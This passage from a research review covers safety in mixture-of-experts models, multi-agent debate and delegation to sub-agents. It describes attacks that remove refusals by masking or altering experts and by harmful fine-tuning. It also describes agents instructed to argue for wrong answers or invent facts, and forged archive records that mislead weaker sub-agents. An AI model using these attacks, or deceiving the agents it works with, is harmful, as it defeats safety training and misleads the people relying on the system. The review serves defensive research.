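How much a single expert matters probably also depends on the model's design. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested several models with their most important experts disabled. Two models with many small experts lost much of their accuracy, while Mixtral, which has eight large experts per layer, kept almost all of its accuracy even without its top ten experts. This may be because Mixtral's experts started as copies of the same network, although its developers have not confirmed that they did.

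Small experts can have very narrow functions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts that join word fragments, continue a sentence after "and" or "but", or supply knowledge of a particular field. These functions are consistent with the finding that routing depends on the topic.

SAFEx lowered Mixtral's refusal rate by almost 20 points by masking two experts, although less specialisation should make a model's safety less dependent on any one expert. Refusal may be concentrated in fewer experts than factual knowledge is, or the refusal test may be more sensitive to damage. The two studies measured different abilities, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

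### When fine-tuning shifts the routing

Fine-tuning can change which experts handle harmful requests, even if nobody touches the router deliberately. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call this safety routing drift. They measure it on harmful requests as

d = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the original router gives expert i and qᵢ is the probability after fine-tuning. The drift is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

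In three models, drift and the share of unsafe answers rose together during fine-tuning. Both rose even when the training data was harmless, but much more when it included harmful examples. Kim and colleagues' remedy, SafeMoE, adds occasional training steps that pull the routing of 100 harmful requests back towards the original. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely.

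| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | After, with routing held near the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

The first three models trained on 5,000 ordinary examples of summarising conversations mixed with 500 harmful examples, while the other three trained only on 500 harmful examples. For OLMoE, the extra steps added about 2% to the training time and lowered its summarising score by 0.4 points.

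This is a strong practical result, but it doesn't prove that routing is what makes the model safe. A router's scores depend on what the earlier layers compute, so training that holds the scores steady also limits how much the rest of the network can change its handling of harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues showed that stable routing does not keep a model safe on its own. They altered the weights of a few experts in several models, which removed most refusals but left the routing largely unchanged. Adding SafeMoE's constraint lowered the attack's average success rate only from 61% to 46%, because harmful requests still went to the altered experts.

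### Retraining the critical experts

The other repair changes what the experts do. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that ordinary safety training can redirect jailbreak prompts to experts that are already safe, leaving the unsafe ones partly uncorrected. After they trained all of OLMoE's weights to resist three kinds of jailbreak, the model gave harmless responses 99–100% of the time, but only 54–61% of the time when they forced it to use its original routing.

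Liang and colleagues' method, RASA, compares successful jailbreaks with plain versions of the same requests that the model refuses, and selects the experts that are more active in the jailbreaks. They call these experts safety-critical, a name others use for the experts in the SAFEx test. But SAFEx used nearly the opposite criterion, picking experts that were prominent when the model refused.

RASA alternates between two steps. It first freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route a disguised request like its plain version. Training on all three kinds of jailbreak raised OLMoE's rate of harmless responses from 10–47% to 98–100%, and Qwen3's from 4–9% to 100%. The OLMoE models trained with RASA still scored 94–96% when their original routing was restored.

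Liang and colleagues then reset the retrained experts, 10–15% of those in each layer, to their original state. The share of harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%, but only to 92% when they reset the same number of random experts. This comparison is of limited use because RASA had changed only the selected experts, so resetting others could undo little of the training. Transplanting the retrained experts into the original model was a better test, and it raised the share of harmless responses from 10% to 74%. Changing this minority of experts was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement, but that doesn't mean the original model's refusals depended on them.

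The repair makes models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The refusal rate for such requests rose from 5% to 24% for Qwen3 and from 17% to 24% for OLMoE, while training all the weights led to rates of 50–97%. RASA was less effective against attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation. An extended version raised the share of harmless responses to these attacks from 20% to 45–55%, so about half of the attacks still succeeded.

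### Experts that always run

Some models have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Meng and colleagues trained only these experts, changing at most 0.25% of a model's weights. Their method reduced attack success by up to 60% and lowered average ability on five tests by at most 1.4%. Combined with a defence that protects the router, it brought the attack success rate down to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone. The method can't be used on models without shared experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral.

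## Does debate correct a mistake or spread it?

In a multi-agent debate, unlike in a plain vote, the models read one another's answers before they vote. A sound model can then correct a flawed one or be misled by it.

Most studies follow a protocol that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several agents first answer the same question independently. In each later round, every agent receives the others' latest answers and reasoning together with its own, and a prompt asks it to reconsider. After a fixed number of rounds, usually two to five, a majority vote over the final answers decides. The agents may be different models or copies of one model, whose answers differ only because the software samples words at random. (AI safety researchers also use "debate" for a different method, in which models argue before a judge.)

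A vote over the first round's answers costs much less, so debate is worthwhile only if the last vote is better than the first.

### Why reading other answers may not help on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that in a simple model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer never changes. Each agent in the model keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

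The counts behave like balls in an urn. Suppose three identical agents share an urn with two white balls for the right answer and one black ball for a wrong one. Each agent draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The agents then add three new balls in the colours they drew.

| White balls drawn | Probability | White balls afterwards | New chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
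| 1 | 22.2% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 4 of 6 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |

The new chances, weighted by their probabilities, average 66.7%, the same as the chance before the draw, though a particular debate can still go well or badly. A sequence is called a martingale when, as here, its expected next value given everything that has happened so far equals its current value.

The general proof is just as short. Suppose an agent has a total count of S and a belief p in the right answer, so pS of its counts are for that answer. If the n agents it reads also have an average belief of p, it expects np right answers from them. Its expected new belief is

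(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

The condition that the average belief is p holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when three agents are arranged in a line and read only their neighbours. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the three beliefs after one round are 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent's belief of 40% is above the average of 38.3%, so it tends to fall in the next round.

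For real debates, the more important assumption is that agents count answers without weighing the arguments, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one.

The theorem concerns only one agent's belief, so the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. In the urn example, a vote among the three agents is right 74.1% of the time before the first exchange and 72.4% after it. After the exchange, the agents have all learned from the same draws, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

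### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate among five copies of a model on seven tests, from arithmetic to common sense. In one form of debate, each agent read the answers of all the others. In a second, each read the answers of only some of the others, and in a third, a central agent combined the answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
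| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate (two rounds) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central agent, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and the vote averaged 69.1%. For Llama, the vote was also ahead on those five, by a little over a point. With three GPT-4 agents, a vote and one round of debate scored within a point of each other on each of four tests.

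The individual agents' accuracy stayed roughly constant on most tests, as the theorem predicts. But Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, and Llama's accuracy in arithmetic rose from 63% to 70% after one exchange.

Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may be due to how researchers extracted answers from the agents' responses. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75% on school mathematics problems and voting scored 67%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to state their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate scored 89%.

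### When debate beats a vote

Debate can improve on voting if something makes right answers more influential than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it in all later rounds. On formal logic questions, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%, but it requires already knowing the answers. A usable version, in which agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer, raised the accuracy of two-round debate with Qwen to 76.3%, still just below that of a plain vote.

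Confidence can also give right answers more influence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the same model of belief but gave confident answers more weight. They proved that this raises the expected belief in the right answer, provided confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. If each right answer in the urn example adds two balls and each wrong one still adds one, the expected chance of a right answer rises from 66.7% to 73.6% in one round.

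Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to give confidence scores that matched their accuracy and to consider each other's scores. They also made the starting answers more diverse by sampling ten and keeping a set of five with as few repeats as possible. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. The table gives averages over their six main tests.

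| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both changes put debate only about two points ahead of voting. Part of that lead may come from the training, which the voting models didn't have. When Zhu and colleagues kept the diverse starting answers but trained the debaters to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence, accuracy was about 74% for Qwen and 70% for Llama.

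Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain from debate over voting into three parts:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

Here H is the share of questions where at least one agent starts with the right answer but the first vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that debate corrects. N is the share where no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of these where the agents reach it through debate. V is the share where the first vote is right, and L is the fraction of these where debate changes the answer to a wrong one.

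Suppose the first vote is right on 70% of questions, and the other 30% divide equally between H and N. If debate recovers 40% of H, solves 10% of N and turns 5% of the right votes wrong, the gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 points. If it turns 12% of the right votes wrong instead, the score falls by 0.9 points. The more accurate the first vote is, the more damage a small tendency to abandon right answers does. Chen's ceiling on voting and routing doesn't apply to debate because debate can solve questions in N, which adds the 1.5 points in this example.

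Even ordinary debate can outperform voting with newer models. Zhao and colleagues compared four debating agents with a vote over twenty answers, using a similar amount of computation. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% across eight tests and voting averaged 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of Qwen's gain came from one set of 60 questions on morals, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%, so the advantage may not be general.

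Their best evidence that arguments matter comes from an experiment that kept the candidate answers the same. The researchers showed an agent right and wrong explanations of equal length, with every mention of an answer removed. The odds of the agent favouring the right answer were at least seven times as high with the right explanations as with the wrong ones, for both models and on both tests. This contradicts the assumption that agents only count answers. A right minority can therefore win when the other agents can check its reasoning.

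Hu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one that merged base and tuned models) proved that debate can beat voting if at least one starting answer clearly fits the truth better than any alternative. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) notes that this result is compatible with the theorem of Choi and colleagues because the two make different assumptions about how strongly a right answer stands out. In the method the paper proposes, one leading agent answers alone and consults others only when its confidence is low. If its confidence is low on 30% of questions, another agent gives it a right answer on half of those, and that answer raises its chance of being right by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. But the proof of this gain assumes that consulting does no harm when the other agents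 are wrong, which may not hold if one of them is flawed.

### A member that never changes its mind

Suppose five agents each hold a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they believe a false claim. Four start at 0, and the fifth is fixed at 1. In each round, the four replace their numbers with the average of all five. After t rounds they stand at

x = 1 − 0.8ᵗ

This gives 0.2 after one round, 0.49 after three and 0.89 after ten, because each round of averaging moves the other four agents closer to the fifth, which never changes its estimate. If each agent votes for whatever it finds more likely, the group rejects the claim after three rounds and accepts it after four. Had the fifth agent also averaged, all five would have reached 0.2 in the first round and stayed there.

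Adding sound members only delays this outcome. With 99 sound members and one fixed at 1, the group reaches 0.10 after ten rounds and 0.63 after a hundred, and it still approaches 1.

This is a case of the DeGroot model from the study of human opinion, which *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) writes as x(t + 1) = Wx(t). The vector x(t) lists the agents' opinions at time t, and each row of W lists the weights one agent gives to every agent's opinion, including its own. The weights in each row add up to one. The immovable agent gives its own opinion a weight of one and all others zero.

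The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an attachment to one's first opinion. In the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), each agent has a stubbornness θ between 0 and 1:

new opinion = (1 − θ) × average of the group + θ × own first opinion

An agent with θ = 1 never moves. If k sound agents start at 0 with the same θ and one other agent is fixed at 1, the sound agents settle at (1 − θ)/(1 + kθ).

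| Stubbornness of the sound agents | After 1 round | After 3 | After 10 | In the end | In the end, with nine sound agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

If the sound agents have some attachment to their first opinions, adding more of them permanently dilutes the error. But the formula works the same way whether the fixed agent is wrong or right, so agents that resist a false claim also resist a correction. One immovable agent with the right answer would eventually convince four mistaken agents that had no such attachment.

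Accumulating evidence, as agents do in the urn model, also slows the takeover. Suppose four agents each start with a total count of five, nearly all for the right answer, and a fifth agent always gives the same wrong answer. After ten rounds, the four agents' expected belief in the wrong answer is about 0.34, compared with 0.89 without accumulation, because each new answer is a smaller share of their growing total. This expected belief still rises slowly towards 1 with more rounds.

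Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matched the behaviour of language-model agents from several families, and that one stubborn, persuasive agent could take over a group. They identify three protections: adding sound agents, making agents more stubborn, or reducing trust in a suspect agent. They prefer the third because extra agents cost money and stubborn ones struggle to agree, so their defence adjusts how much the agents trust one another during the discussion.

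An average can't fall outside the range of the starting opinions, so *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) argues that neither averaging model can describe debates in which opinions move outside that range. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a constant to the average to account for biases that don't depend on the agents' starting opinions.

Such biases can mislead a group even without a stubborn member. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models each slightly distorted the opinions that passed through them. In groups of easily swayed agents, these distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Agents anchored to their first opinions drifted much less.

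### Members that argue for a wrong answer

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of a member that won't change its answer. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the researchers told one copy to defend a given wrong answer and convince the others. The table gives the change in the majority vote's accuracy from the first round to the last, in percentage points. The first vote already includes the adversary's wrong answer, so the change measures the adversary's influence on the other two copies.

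| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

The exception was GPT-4o, the most capable of the five, whose sound copies agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start. Every adversary was a copy of the model it faced, so these results don't cover a strong model facing a more persuasive one.

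Extending the debate to nine rounds did not help, because agents that had accepted the wrong answer rarely switched back to the right one. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy from round to round. A warning about a possible adversary helped some models but not others.

These models are now old, but newer ones can also be misled. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one member trained to persuade cut the accuracy of three sound Qwen3.5-9B agents from 69% to 25%, even though it had no vote. Training the sound agents to resist persuasion largely removed the effect.

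### Weak members without bad intentions

A member can mislead the others without trying to. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put models of different strength in groups of three and had them debate for two rounds. Mistral-7B was by far the weakest, with 34–42% accuracy on its own. Each cell gives the accuracy of the vote before and after debate.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
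|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

The Llama group lost about twice as much accuracy through debate when it included Mistral. After debate, the mixed group was close to its members' mean accuracy in common sense (50.2% against 51.9%), below it in general knowledge (43.6% against 48.4%) and well above it in mathematics. It never fell to Mistral's level, so a weak member without a fixed position did not produce the weakest-link pattern. The pair of GPT-4o-mini agents lost at most two points, barely more than the test's uncertainty. The group with one of each model gained on two of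 the three tests.

Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the models were too inclined to agree, so they told the models to maximise a reward for correct answers. This did not reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases increased them.

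### Agreement on a wrong answer

Debate usually ends in agreement, but the agreement may be no more accurate than the first vote. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous. They usually settled on the initial majority's answer, and unanimous wrong answers most often arose this way.

Debate sometimes overturns a correct majority. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten Ministral agents either debated or revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. Debate got 100 questions wrong that the agents solved when working alone, about a third of the test, and the opposite happened on 5.7%. In 96 of those 100 debates, at least one agent had answered correctly in the first round, and in 56 a majority had. In the same experiments, debating Qwen2.5-7B agents reached 90% agreement but only 61% accuracy.

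Longer debates are more likely to end in a wrong answer, though perhaps not because of their length. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that ended after one round were right about 82% of the time and longer ones 46% of the time. Hard questions probably take longer to settle, which could explain the difference. In a small trial with 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found little benefit from extra rounds and more from extra agents.

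The same debate can correct some mistakes and erase some right answers. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the accuracy of the agents' majority vote rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over five rounds, but the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. By then, the majority was right on every question that any agent got right, so further debate had no correct minority answers to recover.

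*Silent Dissent* (2026) found traces of an agent's original answer in its internal activity after it had switched to the group's answer. But counting these hidden answers instead of the stated ones did not reliably make the group more accurate.

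## What happens when a strong agent relies on a weaker one?

Agents in a debate all see the question and can check one another's reasoning, but an orchestrator that delegates a search may see only the sub-agent's report. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a sub-agent reads files in its own context and returns only a summary, to keep material that nobody will need again out of the main conversation. The documentation also recommends using cheaper models such as Haiku to control costs. If the cheaper model misjudges a file, the stronger one may have no way to detect the error.

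### A forged record in a file store

Wang and Mannby tested this with 180 made-up facts, so that no model could know the answers in advance. In one example, Kessa Lorn designed the Velra compact and Kessa Cole surveyed a nearby road. An agent has to search a store of files and say which of the two designed the compact. The store contains the genuine record and a forgery that supports the wrong name.

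Nearly all the forgeries were dated earlier than the record they supposedly corrected and lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. One kind was a note in which a supposed senior archivist said that earlier readers had misread the record. Another attack used five forged documents in a store of 35 files, combining such a note with a correction notice and later sources that repeated the false reading.

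A failure counted only if the agent answered correctly without the forgery and wrongly with it. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, respectively. The table gives the number of failures out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
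|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |

The orchestrators caught these forgeries almost every time when they searched the store themselves, but failed on 11–42% of the facts when a weaker model did the searching. Delegation caused no failures when the store contained no forgery. In small tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, the orchestrator failed in none of 59 trials when it worked alone and in 32 of 60 when it used a weaker sub-agent.

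### Does safety track the minimum?

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety largely tracks that of its least safe model, which is the weakest-link pattern, but only one of the three rows clearly fits. With the archivist's note in Claude Code, the system's 20 failures are close to the weaker model's 22. In Codex, its 44 failures are about halfway between the weaker model's 58 and the two models' mean of 29. With the five forged documents, its 75 failures are close to the mean of 68.5 and far below the weaker model's 136. The system was much less safe than its orchestrator in all three cases.

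The system also often failed on different facts from the weaker model. With the five forged documents, Haiku alone got 136 facts wrong and 44 right. The system failed on 57 of the 136, almost exactly as many as expected if the two sets of failures were unrelated, and on 18 of the 44. With the archivist's note, the overlap was 5 of 22 facts in Claude Code and 20 of 58 in Codex, compared with about 2 and 14 expected by chance. Only the Codex overlap was statistically significant.

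This doesn't rule out the sub-agent as the cause, because its failures may vary from one run to the next. When Wang and Mannby repeated a measurement on the same fact, the result changed 13% of the time. The instructions also differed. The weaker model alone had to choose between two names, whereas an orchestrator would ask it to summarise the store's contents. Testing the weaker model alone therefore gives at best a rough idea of how often the system will fail, and little idea of where.

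The agent that most affects a system's performance can be different from the one that most affects its safety. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters sub-agents of three sizes and tested the system on GAIA, a set of tasks that need several steps and tools. When the orchestrator reasoned at length before acting, sub-agent size made little difference. The system scored 23.0% with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0% with 8 billion and 23.6% with 32 billion. Without that reasoning, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. A developer who looked only at task scores might reasonably choose the smallest sub-agents without learning how they handle forged evidence.

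### Falsehoods that fool the strong model too

Wang and Mannby report that orchestrators failed only twice in 1,080 trials when they read the store themselves, but that total leaves out several forgeries that fooled them.

| Forgery | Product | Orchestrator alone | With weaker sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction notice | Claude Code | 31 | 128 |
| Correction notice | Codex | 172 | 180 |
| Correction notice without the two flaws | Claude Code | 175 | 173 |
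| Correction notice without the two flaws | Codex | 180 | 180 |
| Five forged documents | Codex | 99 | 122 |
| Several sources repeating the error | Codex | 0 | 0 |

Delegation makes little difference if a forgery fools both models or neither. The large effects come from forgeries that a careful reader catches and a careless one misses, which is the kind Wang and Mannby designed. Their results show how much harm a weak sub-agent can do, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. A more familiar attack, planting text that gives the agents an explicit instruction, failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried it.

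The risk also depends on which sub-agent a product uses. Wang and Mannby describe a cheaper one as the default in both products. In October 2025, Haiku 4.5 did run Explore, Claude Code's built-in file-search agent, according to product manager Catherine Wu (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Anthropic's current documentation, Explore runs on the same model as the main conversation, except that it often runs on Opus when the main model is Fable. User-defined sub-agents also run on the main model by default. Someone who keeps these settings is therefore closer to the equal-model condition, which had zero failures, than to the Haiku condition. But users can still choose Haiku to save money, and the orchestrator can pick another model when it starts a sub-agent.

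### Is the weak model or the delegation to blame?

Wang and Mannby argue that the failures come from the sub-agent's weakness, not from delegation itself. In addition to the results with equal models in the two products, they tested eight pairs of models in a simple program of their own, using several forged sources that repeated the error. Orchestrators with equal sub-agents failed in 11 of 540 trials, while those with weaker sub-agents failed in 553 of 900. Some of the weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are far behind the models developers would choose today.

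Delegating to an equal model can still lower accuracy in other tasks. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up facts such as the release years of books and the growth rates of countries. Each model either searched the web itself or delegated every search to copies of itself. For facts from before the end of the models' training data, average accuracy was 77% with or without delegation. For newer facts, delegation lowered it from 75% to 66%. GPT-5 lost the most accuracy, while Qwen3 often did better with delegation.

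Some errors began with the orchestrator's request. For a question about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 asked its sub-agent for the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015, which was wrong for the novel. Other errors arose when the sub-agent reported back, because the orchestrator received only final answers and not the failed searches behind them. When a website had refused access, models that searched for themselves got 73% of the items right, compared with 54% for those that had to delegate.

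Delegation between copies of one model can also change how they treat harmful requests. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that full compliance fell from 20% to 4% for Claude and rose from 31% to 78% for DeepSeek when the models delegated, but the researchers also put the orchestrators under pressure to finish the task.

### What the sub-agent's report leaves out

Wang and Mannby favour the explanation that the orchestrator no longer reads the evidence itself. Claude Code passes on the sub-agent's messages, so they could compare what the two models noticed. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out their missing provenance (where a record comes from) in all 180 cases and accepted the false claim once. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 cases.

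| Haiku's report | Reports | Opus accepted the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the missing provenance | 96 | 21 (22%) |
| Did not mention it | 84 | 54 (64%) |

Omitted warnings explain only part of the effect. Even when the report contained the warning, Opus accepted the claim far more often than when it read the files itself. With the archivist's note, the warning made no clear difference. Opus failed after 4 of the 55 reports that included the warning and 16 of the 125 that didn't.

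Delegation may also reduce the orchestrator's opportunity to check claims. With the five forged documents, Opus averaged 6.3 tool-using turns when it searched the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where a single text search can confirm or refute a claim. Wang and Mannby call this explanation a hypothesis because delegation changes both the number of checks and what the orchestrator sees. To separate the two effects, they would have to keep the delegation and vary only the checking.

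The test's design also limits what it can show about checking. To force Claude Code to delegate, the researchers took away the orchestrator's file tools, so Opus could ask the sub-agent again but could not open the record itself. In normal use it has those tools, so an orchestrator that does check may fail less often than the test measured.

Orchestrators may trust a claim more because it comes from a sub-agent. In one comparison, models accepted the same false text in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from another agent. Across 18 models, those most likely to accept a forged document tended to be least likely to accept another agent's unsupported claim. GPT-5.6-sol always accepted the document and never accepted the unsupported claim, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, accepted the document 8% of the time and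 the claim 51% of the time. A model that resists other agents' claims in a debate may therefore still accept forged evidence.

### Showing the aggregator the source

Wang and Mannby also tested whether an error passes further along a chain. An attacker misled a worker, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator that saw neither the attack nor the original passage. The worker accepted the false answer in 757 of 780 trials, and the aggregator repeated it in 751 of those. The five aggregators included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and each repeated at least 98% of the worker's errors. No aggregator made a mistake when the worker was honest.

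We can learn little about the aggregators' judgement from these figures, because the facts were fictional and the worker's report was the only evidence. Even a perfect reasoner would have had little reason to doubt it. When the researchers added the source passage, the aggregators made no mistakes in 780 trials, although the attacker had misled the workers as often as before. This is strong evidence for showing the aggregator the source, at least when the source is short enough to read and an attacker has not altered it.

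The evidence for sceptical checking is weaker, because each version had only 40 trials in a real product. Without protection, the system failed 15 times. It failed 3 times when a checker required the sub-agent to quote the original record, and once when the checker had only a warning that the store might be unreliable. An orchestrator told to read the record itself never failed.

Wang and Mannby conclude that suspicion alone is enough, but one failure in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%, and three failures in 40 with a rate of up to about 20%. Suspicion also helps only if the forgery has flaws to find, and forgeries without the two flaws fooled even the strong models. These counts also don't show how many genuine corrections a suspicious checker would reject.

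### Mixtures of agents

An aggregator that receives several reports can at least compare them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design in which models work in layers. The models in the first layer answer the user's question independently. Each model in a later layer reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. A single aggregator then writes the final answer from the last layer's answers, which it is told to read critically because some may be biased or wrong.

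On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares a system's answers to 805 requests with those of an older version of GPT-4. The win rate is the share of comparisons the system wins, corrected for answer length. A mixture of six open models reached 65.1%, while GPT-4o reached 57.5%. The choice of aggregator, the model that combines the others' answers, affected the win rate more than the choice of the models that supplied those answers. In a smaller version with two layers, the win rate ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on the aggregator, and from 53.3% to 63.8% depending on which model supplied the first answers.

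Weak members can lower the quality of a mixture even when they are honest. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the answers of six different models with six answers from the best one, and the win rate rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. *ReM-MoA* (2026) likewise finds that results depend on the members' diversity, but more on their quality.

### One deceptive agent among seven

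*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested how a dishonest agent affects a mixture. The mixture had three agents in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator, usually Llama-3.1-70B. That model won 38.1% of comparisons on its own, and the mixture won 49.2% when every agent was honest. When one agent in the second layer was told to argue that the answers it had read were wrong, inventing facts if necessary, the mixture's win rate fell to 37.9%. The mixture lost its advantage but was not clearly worse than the aggregator alone.

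The deceiver in that test was Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model tried in this role. Mixtral-8x22B as the deceiver lowered the win rate from 48.3% to 43.8%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B lowered it from 46.5% to 39.5%. When all three agents in the second layer were deceptive, the win rate was 24.7%, far below the aggregator's win rate alone.

The second test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator couldn't see the passage and relied on hints from the other agents. The honest agents knew the right answer but could not state it outright. One kind of deceiver argued for a wrong answer, and a stronger kind also argued against the right one. Some also wrote their hints without reading those from the first layer. In some trials, each agent saw only its own part of the passage. The table gives accuracy with one deceiver in the second layer.

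| Deceiver | Llama-70B aggregator, whole passage | Llama-70B aggregator, divided passage | Mixtral aggregator, divided passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% |
| Argues for a wrong answer | 96.4% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| Also argues against the right answer | 87.8% | 80.2% | 68.7% |
| Also ignores the first layer | – | 68.5% | 44.3% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 97.2% for the honest mixture with Mixtral. The fall from 92.8% to 44.3% is the most severe that Wolf and colleagues found with a single deceiver. It occurred with the more vulnerable aggregator, a divided passage and the most damaging kind of deceiver. With a whole passage and a deceiver that merely argued for a wrong answer, the loss was one percentage point.

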